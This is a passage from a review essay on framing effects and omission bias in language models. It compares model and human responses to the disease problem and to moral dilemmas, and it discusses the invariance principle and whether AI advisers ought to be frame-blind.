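| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original versions, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, against 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on about 10 million human responses, which made almost no difference here.

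GPT-4o-mini hardly reacted here when a few words reversed the facts, although it reacted strongly in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios and Zhang and colleagues' advice questions, where the wording changed but the facts did not. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits a model that responds more to the emotional tone of familiar phrases than to their meaning.

Schröder and colleagues go further and argue that models generalise to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning, so psychologists shouldn't use them as participants. Their data support the caution about participants better than the general theory of how models generalise. Two of the four models were small or old, and the two Llama models responded to the changes more often. The prompts also included example scenarios with ratings, which may have led a model to match new scenarios to familiar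 ones. People's ratings of the altered scenarios lay closer to the middle of the scale, and a narrower range by itself lowers correlations.

### What a human comparison can show

A human sample is most useful when people answer the same questions as the models, in the same format and at about the same time. Cheung and colleagues could conclude that chat models had a stronger omission bias than people because both had answered the same dilemmas. Ge and colleagues found that their participants' choices were close to random on gambles over losses, which a comparison with a textbook average would have hidden.

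Even a well-matched sample can mislead about the size of the framing effect, because asking one model many times isn't the same as asking many people. Suppose a change of wording sways 40 people in 100, so the framing gap is 40 points. A model that resembled one of those 40 would have a gap near 100 points, and a model that resembled one of the other 60 would have a gap near zero. Either model would differ from the group as a whole while behaving like an ordinary member of it.

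Wang and Redelmeier gave GPT-4 the personas of 500 clinicians, but found that the clinicians' invented characteristics made little difference to the size of the biases, so the model was in effect a single respondent. One model's answers can also vary much less than people's. In Schröder and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini rated the execution of surrendering troops −4 in all ten runs, while people's ratings averaged −2.49 with a standard deviation of 2.37. Using several models helps only partly, since Lior and colleagues found that their models agreed with one another more than their human raters did.

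Sauter and Schirmer pooled all 132 people into a single respondent, which let them score people and models in the same way. But a score of 60% reflects disagreement between people in the human data and variation in a single model's answers in the model data.

Forced choices cause a different problem, because people in a survey will pick one of two options even when they have no settled view, while a chatbot in ordinary use might ask a question or decline to choose. When Zhang and colleagues allowed "uncertain" as an answer, changing the wording almost never flipped a model from "yes" to "no". Models did move into and out of "uncertain", and a forced choice would have turned many of those moves into apparent reversals or hidden them. A fair comparison also requires giving people and models the same answer options. In WildFrame, models could answer "neutral", but people were asked only for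 positive or negative.

The age of the human data adds another uncertainty. The original physicians answered in 1982, before framing effects became standard teaching in psychology, and doctors today might respond differently. Unlike those physicians, GPT-4 was very probably trained on text about the experiment.

Crowd workers in fresh samples may now use chatbots to answer. To check for this, Lior and colleagues had eight graduate students label 160 sentences without access to a model. The students agreed slightly more with the models than with the other human raters, and all but one of the crowd workers leaned more towards the human side than the students did. This suggests that the crowd workers mostly answered without chatbots.

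### Whether the reasons are the same

People and models can give similar answers for different reasons. One way to test whether the reasons differ is to find a change that removes the framing effect in people, then see whether the same change removes it in a model.

Macchi and Zulato found such a change for the surgery problem. In the mortality version, 10 patients die during surgery, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. Each figure includes the one before, but many students added them up and got 108 deaths out of 100 patients. The same mistake gives 101 for radiation, so radiation looks better, even though more patients die within five years (78 against 66). When Macchi and Zulato wrote "22 more" and "34 more" instead of the running totals, the framing effect disappeared.

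This explanation would apply to GPT-4 only if it did the same sum. This could be tested simply by giving GPT-4 the clearer version. If its gap stayed near 63 points, misread totals could not be the cause.

Stating both halves of the outcome, instead of only one, removed the framing effect in Druckman's participants, and stating both probabilities nearly removed it in the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. This is weak evidence that the effect has the same cause in people and models, because nearly any respondent would treat two such similar prompts alike.

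A model might also imitate published results. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) looked for signs of this in Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, using illusions about the passing of time. The model's written reasoning referred to psychological research or a named theory in 386 of 1,000 cases. The model chose the answer that the illusion predicts in 80.7% of those cases and 81.7% of the others, so mentioning the research made no detectable difference. That doesn't rule out recall, because a model can reproduce a pattern from its training text without mentioning the source.

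A model's wrong answers can also show that its errors have different causes from people's. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models from 2023 twelve classic reasoning tasks, ten times each. GPT-3.5 made about twice as many errors unlike people's as human-like ones, and GPT-4 made more than three times as many.

A model can give the same wrong answer as people for a different reason, so its reasoning matters as well as its answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the third. Switching doubles the chance of winning, but most people think it makes no difference because two doors remain. Llama 2 7B also concluded that it makes no difference, but only after writing that the contestant would lose by staying and win by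 switching, so its error did not come from the human intuition that the two doors are equally likely.

These models are old, and current ones rarely fail such puzzles. But the example also applies to framing studies that record only the final choice, because a model and a person could both switch choices when the wording changes from "saved" to "die", but for unrelated reasons.

The framing effects in these studies resemble human ones mainly in direction, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and the seven models in Kraishan's study differed even in that. The size of the effects ranges from zero to larger than in most human samples, and the match with people across items is moderate at best. Nobody has yet shown that framing changes models' choices for the same reasons it changes people's.

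## What imitating human choices implies for invariance

Wording affects people's choices, and language models learn by predicting what people write. This is a theoretical reason to expect models to show framing effects that grow with model size. Whether a model should show them depends on what the model is for.

### Why a better predictor learns the wording

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its penalty, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next, so the penalty is 1 bit if that probability was 50% and 2 bits if it was 25%. Over many examples, the total penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows.

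Suppose the training text contained many people's answers to the disease problem, half under each wording, and they chose as students did in 1981, when 72% picked the sure option under "saved" and 22% under "die". A model that ignored the wording would have to give the sure option the same probability under both. The best single value would be 47%, which is 25 points too low for "saved" and 25 points too high for "die".

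| Model's prediction | Sure option, "saved" | Sure option, "die" | Average cost per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the wording | 47% | 47% | 1.00 bits |
| Matches people | 72% | 22% | 0.81 bits |
| Exaggerates the effect | 95% | 5% | 1.14 bits |

Learning how the wording affects choices reduces a model's loss by about 0.19 bits per choice. The matching model still has a loss of 0.81 bits per choice because the students disagreed, and their individual choices can't be predicted from the wording alone.

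Training favours any pattern that lowers the penalty, but a small model has room for only so many patterns and first learns those that lower it most. A small model may therefore never learn a pattern that saves 0.19 bits on a rare kind of passage, while a larger one can. On this argument, the framing gap of base models should widen with size, and the widening should begin at larger sizes for weaker effects. With the 63% and 41% that Kühberger gives as typical of close copies of the disease problem, learning the effect of the wording saves only about 0.035 bits, less than a fifth as much.

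The gap should also grow no larger than the human one. A model that predicted 95% and 5% would do worse than one that ignored the wording, because it would be penalized heavily for every student who chose the other option. Prediction alone therefore can't explain gaps larger than people's, though the way a model turns probabilities into answers can. A model that had learned 72% and 22% exactly, but always gave its most probable answer, would choose the sure option every time under one wording and never under the other, a gap of 100 points. At a randomness setting of 0.7, a common default, the same model would choose the sure option 79% and 14% of the time, a gap of 65 points.

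### What the argument assumes

The main assumption is that the training text contains such choices along with the wording people saw. People rarely choose between two public health programmes in ordinary writing. Textbooks describe the 1981 experiment, but they usually print both wordings and the percentages together. A model could learn to recite these without learning to choose as the students did.

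A model may not need examples of explicit human choices to acquire framing biases. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that patterns of word use carry cognitive biases just as they carry social stereotypes. If male names appear more often near the word "philosopher", a model can link philosophers with men even if it never reads that philosophers are men. Similarly, people may write more hopefully about a treatment with a 90% survival rate than about one with a 10% mortality rate, and a model that learned this pattern would lean toward the survival wording before encountering any framing experiment.

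Models might also pick up a bias by reading descriptions of it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) asked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B whether to accept each of a series of coin tosses that won $6 or lost some other amount. They used the answers to estimate loss aversion, which is how many times as heavily a loss weighs as an equal gain. GPT-4o's loss aversion was 1.09 with nothing to read beforehand. It was 1.79 after the model read the abstract of a research review that put people's average at 1.96, and 1.04 after it read one that put the average at 1.07. The first review treats loss aversion as a departure from sound choice, yet reading it made the model more loss-averse. Qwen moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 to 1.17.

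The models also copied human choices regardless of how strong the evidence was. When Yechiam and Tarabeih described an invented experiment in which people were loss-averse, GPT-4o's loss-aversion figure was 1.22 if the experiment had 43 participants and 1.26 if it had 10,583.

This supports the prediction argument less than it may seem to. The prompts with abstracts told the models to answer using only the information provided, so copying the reported behaviour was close to following instructions. Reading a paper in a prompt also differs from training on it. The result does make it plausible that research on framing could spread framing effects, as when Bini and colleagues' summary of prospect theory made models' answers more human-like. But it doesn't show that this happens in pretraining.

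There is little direct evidence from base models. Under the imitation argument, they should show human-sized biases before any tuning, but Cheung and colleagues found no strong omission bias in the Llama 3.1 base model, and the base models that Itzhak and colleagues tested scored near zero and may have been guessing. On WildFrame's reworded product reviews, larger Llama and Mistral models matched people's responses more closely, as expected, but larger Gemma models matched them less closely.

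### Why it doesn't settle what an assistant recommends

Even if the argument is right, it concerns how a model predicts people's answers. Tuning instead rewards responses that raters like or that solve a problem. A tuned model may still be able to predict how people choose without choosing that way itself.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, separated these two abilities. They used 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 survey of Americans to test three open base models and the tuned version of each. In the first task, emulation, the model answered many times as if it were a survey participant, and the researchers compared the spread of its answers with that of the real participants. In the second, estimation, they asked the model directly what percentage of people would choose each answer. The table gives the average error, which is the share of answers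 that would have to move to a different option to match the survey.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26% | 46% | 24% | 21% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 28% | 29% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27% | 43% | 22% | 19% |

Base models were better at emulation in all three pairs, and tuned models were better at estimation in two. When a tuned model answered as a participant, its replies were too alike, even at a sampling temperature of 1.5. One proposed explanation is that tuning settles a model into a single assistant character, which then has to play each participant. A simpler one is that tuning just makes outputs less varied.

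The base models were not very good at emulating human choices, however. They barely beat the 27% error that comes from splitting the answers evenly among the four options. By the same measure, the 47% prediction for the disease problem has an error of 25% under each wording, so a model could be about this accurate and still miss the framing effect entirely. Grief-Albert and colleagues couldn't test whether the difference between base and tuned models persists in the largest systems, because developers don't release the base versions.

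A tuned model might therefore estimate the 1981 percentages correctly and still recommend the same programme under both wordings. It might also reverse its recommendation every time the wording changes, which a prediction that people are divided would not justify. Knowing how a model was pretrained doesn't tell us which of these it will do.

### The invariance principle

People's answers to the disease problem are the right target for a predictor and a poor guide for a decision-maker. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, set out why. They listed four principles behind expected utility theory and ranked them by how hard each is to give up:

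- Cancellation: ignore any event in which the options turn out the same.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.
- Dominance: choose an option that is better in one event and at least as good in every other.
- Invariance: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference."

Many theorists had already dropped cancellation, and some had dropped transitivity. Tversky and Kahneman considered dominance and invariance essential to any theory of how people should choose, but showed that people regularly violate both.

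If a choice reverses with the wording, it can't come from one stable preference between outcomes. Whether someone prefers 200 certain survivors or the gamble, they should choose the same option under both wordings, however cautious or reckless they are, because the wording doesn't change what happens to the 600 people. An indifferent person could let the wording break the tie, but a slight improvement to the sure option, such as saving 210 people, should then lead them to choose it under both wordings.

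Another experiment in the 1986 paper shows the inconsistency within individuals as well as between groups. Tversky and Kahneman asked 72 physicians to choose treatments for a 40-year-old man with a tumour who would die within a month without treatment.

| Description | Longer life | Shorter life | Chose the shorter life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 20% chance of about 30 years | 25% chance of about 18 years | 32% |
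| Two stages, with a 25% chance that the tumour is treatable at all | If treatable, 80% chance of about 30 years | If treatable, certainty of about 18 years | 68% |

The two descriptions are equivalent, because a 25% chance that the tumour is treatable followed by an 80% chance of success makes 20%, and a 25% chance followed by certain success makes 25%. Yet 56% of the physicians who chose the longer life in the first version chose the shorter one in the second. The word "certainty" seems to have attracted them, although it applied only if the tumour turned out to be treatable. Lives were at stake, but neither version reworded survival as death, so a model could pass every gain-loss test and still fail this one.

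Tversky and Kahneman also showed some people both versions of the disease problem and discussed with them the conflict between the two answers. Many wanted to keep both answers but also wanted them to be consistent. Tversky and Kahneman compared this to a visual illusion, in which one line still looks longer after you have measured both and found that it isn't.

They described two ways to guarantee invariance. One is to convert every problem to a standard form before choosing, as Zhang and colleagues in effect did by including both the success and failure probabilities in each question. The other is to rank options by their average outcome, as reasoning models nearly do with money gambles. But the two disease programmes save the same number of people on average, so this second rule ranks them equally, and the wording can still decide the choice.

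### "At least 200"

Some critics deny that the two versions of the disease problem describe the same outcomes. In everyday speech, a number often means "at least" that many, as when a host who needs 200 chairs and has 250 says "we have 200 chairs". The psychologist David Mandel argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure option saves 200 or more people under the first wording and 200 or fewer under the second, so it is sensible to prefer it only under the first.

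Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% took the sure gain and 26% the sure loss, a gap of 32 points. With "exactly", 59% took the sure gain and 43% the sure loss, which halved the gap to 16 points. But each group had only about 38 people, and the reduction could easily be due to chance.

In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) report that they repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also used the word in classroom versions for years. In the two most recent, with 250 students in total, 63% took the sure gain and 25% the sure loss. Mandel welcomed the replication and published a longer reply on his own site.

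The "at least" reading may explain part of the effect in some people, but it can't easily explain a 38-point gap when the question says "exactly". Adding "exactly" is a more informative test than Druckman's experiment, which stated both halves of the outcome. If at least 200 of 600 people live and at least 400 die, the numbers must be exact, so stating both halves removes the ambiguity and the one-sided description together. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues' successful remedy can't tell us whether the models had been swayed by tone or had read the single probability as a minimum. Adding "exactly" would help to distinguish these explanations.

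A broader version of the objection is that speakers reveal something by their choice of words. Someone who calls a glass half empty may be hinting that it was full a moment ago, and a doctor who mentions a treatment's survival rate may be hinting that the treatment is good. *On glasses half full or half empty*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that the dispute is therefore mostly about interpretation. On this view, researchers must establish what a listener reasonably took the words to mean before asking whether the choice was rational.

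This defence depends on the speaker knowing something relevant. It is reasonable when a physician chooses the wording for a patient. When a patient types a question into a chatbot, the wording may reveal the patient's mood or where they read about the treatment, but it gives no new evidence about whether the treatment works.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Omission bias faces a different objection, because many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. They can coherently answer "no" to both halves of a paired dilemma, a pattern OMIT scores as omission bias.

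Suppose someone deciding what to do about the injured deer counts harm they cause as twice as bad as the same harm they allow. They rate the harm of the deer's continued suffering at 10. The table shows how they would answer for two ratings of how bad its death is.

| Badness of the deer's death | Friend waits for your word: harm if you say yes / no | Friend is about to act: harm if you say yes / no | Answers |
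|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 / 10 | 20 / 8 | No, no |
| 3 | 6 / 10 | 20 / 3 | Yes, no |

In the first row, saying "yes" to a waiting friend causes a death (8, doubled to 16), and saying "no" allows suffering (10). Stopping a friend who is about to act causes the suffering (10, doubled to 20), and not stopping them allows the death (8). Inaction is better both times. The person's preference is stable, but it covers their own part in the outcome as well as the outcome itself. They will answer "no" twice whenever neither harm is more than twice as bad as the other, and favour the same outcome both times when the difference is larger.

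This moral view therefore predicts that double "no" answers cluster in the closest dilemmas, which matches what Lee and colleagues found. These answers were more common in pairs on which their role-played philosophies disagreed, and the rate rose as the philosophies gave more varied answers. But a model that says "no" when it is unsure would produce the same pattern. Lee and colleagues note that their rate doesn't imply that either acting or not acting is morally better.

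Philosophers dispute whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm deserves any weight. In a pair of cases by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, while another plans to do the same but finds his cousin already drowning by accident and watches. The second man seems no better than the first, which suggests that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives Warren Quinn's reply that the distinction concerns justification more than other kinds of moral evaluation. Both men could be equally wicked even if killing someone requires a stronger justification than letting them die.

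Wording may also affect which acts count as doing harm, which creates a further difficulty. Colombo (2018), in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, proposes this as an explanation of the disease problem. Under "saved", the starting point is that all 600 die, so the sure option looks like rescuing 200 and failing to prevent the other deaths. Under "die", the starting point is that nobody has died, so the same option looks like causing 400 deaths. On this account, people choose the sure option under "saved" because they see it as preventing harm, and gamble under "die" to avoid doing harm.

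If this is right, the framing effect and omission bias are partly the same thing. The defence of the double "no" is also weaker, because a distinction that changes with the description is a poor basis for a principle. *Doing, Allowing, Framing* (Colombo, 2024) takes up this research, which suggests that people's intuitions about doing and allowing are far from reliable. That doesn't prove the distinction is false, though, since people can apply a sound principle badly.

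One kind of test avoids this dispute by changing the wording of the question but not the act. When the friend is about to kill the deer, a researcher can ask "Will you stop them?" or "Will you let them go ahead?" Doing nothing means "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it has no reason to answer "no" to both. Cheung and colleagues used rewordings of this kind in their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, and stress that the models' decisions changed even when the physical action stayed the same. A moral difference between acting and not acting can't justify those changes.

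Huang's *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) gives a formula for such cases. The probability that a model endorses a course of action is

*P* = σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, θ is the model's underlying lean towards the action, *m* is the push from the wording, which changes sign when the question is reversed, and *s* controls how decisive the model is. Suppose θ is 1, *m* is 2 and *s* is 1. The model endorses the action 95% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other, though its lean without any push would give 73%. Either question alone would badly misrepresent the model, and asking both recovers the lean.

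### Standing in for people and advising them

Researchers increasingly use models in place of survey respondents or experiment participants. These models should reproduce the human framing gap. If a health ministry wanted to know how the public would react to an announcement that 400 people will die, a simulated public that answered both wordings identically would give it the wrong forecast. The model's gap should match the human one, so a gap of 100 points is as much a failure as a gap of zero, and so is a gap that has the right average size but appears in the wrong scenarios.

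An adviser, unlike a model that imitates human choices, should not be swayed by framing. Other things being equal, it should give the same recommendation to a patient who asks about a treatment that works 60% of the time and to one who asks about a treatment that fails 40% of the time. When the gain and loss framings really are equivalent, the adviser's gap should be zero, whatever the gap is in people's choices.

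Cheung and colleagues asked their models both to simulate people and to give advice. An omission bias stronger than people's makes the simulation inaccurate. When a model gives advice, switching from "yes" to "no" after a harmless rewording is wrong even if people do it too, so resembling people more closely would not fix the problem.

Telling a model to act like a human doesn't reliably make it choose as people do, and it can produce well-known biases that people don't show on the same problem. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) gave people and models six choice problems. Models told to act as participants who were highly susceptible to biases such as framing showed strong biases on all six, including two, an attribute-framing problem and an investment problem, on which the human participants showed none.

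Simulated users can also add biases of their own. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared how human and simulated users ranked replies from four chatbots. The researchers shuffled the replies, so without position bias each position would be ranked best 25% of the time. One type of simulated user ranked the first-listed reply best in 44.9% of trials and the last-listed in 7.2%, a far stronger position bias than people had. Other preferences, such as for longer replies, were similar in people and simulations. Checking only the length preference would have wrongly suggested that the simulated users were accurate stand-ins for people.

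Grief-Albert and colleagues' results suggest that, for simulating human choices, a base model is better for generating varied individual answers and a tuned model is usually better for estimating percentages. Testing either on the disease problem would not prove much, because the model may already know the published result. A new scenario, with fresh human answers to check against, would be a fairer test.

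### Whether less bias means better decisions

Dentella and colleagues give two reasons to question whether developers should remove every framing effect and omission bias from models that give advice. The first is that what psychologists call biases are often shortcuts that lead people to satisfactory decisions, and whether one helps or harms depends on the situation. A physician may describe a treatment positively because the alternatives are worse, and a patient who responds to that isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

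Dentella and colleagues' second point is that removing a bias doesn't make a model neutral. Suppose a self-driving car is about to hit three pedestrians but could swerve and hit one instead. If it is biased towards inaction, it will carry straight on. Without that bias it must still do something, and whoever corrects it has to decide what. Developers can reduce a social stereotype by balancing the training data, but a cognitive bias has no such obvious correction. The researchers conclude that developers need to say which biases they want models to keep and why, especially because people tend to trust machines that sound confident and impartial.

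The neutrality argument is strong for omission bias. Training a model never to answer "no" twice on OMIT would rule out the moral view, held by many users, that doing harm is worse than allowing it. An adviser could defensibly keep some preference for inaction if it applied the preference consistently and could explain it.

The case against requiring invariance is weaker when only the wording changes. Requiring a model to give the same answer to "Will you stop them?" and its exact reversal prevents the phrasing from deciding the answer, without favouring either outcome. The defence of framing effects as useful shortcuts is also weaker for a chatbot than for a patient, because the chatbot can restate the question in full before answering and is usually not under time pressure.

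Even here, though, removing the bias leaves the decision open. In the disease problem, a model could close its framing gap in several ways.

| Adviser | Recommends the sure option, "saved" | Recommends the sure option, "die" | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always gambles | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Picks without regard to the wording | 47% | 47% | 0 |

All three policies are free of framing bias. The first always accepts 400 deaths, and the second always accepts a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths. The third is the frame-blind predictor from the start of the argument, and it would give two people with the same question different advice by chance. A developer who tuned a model until the gap reached zero would have chosen one of these policies, or something between them, perhaps without noticing. An adviser could also explain that both programmes save 200 people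 on average and that the choice depends on how much risk the decision-maker is willing to take. That answer is the same under both wordings, but a test that accepts only "A" or "B" cannot record it.
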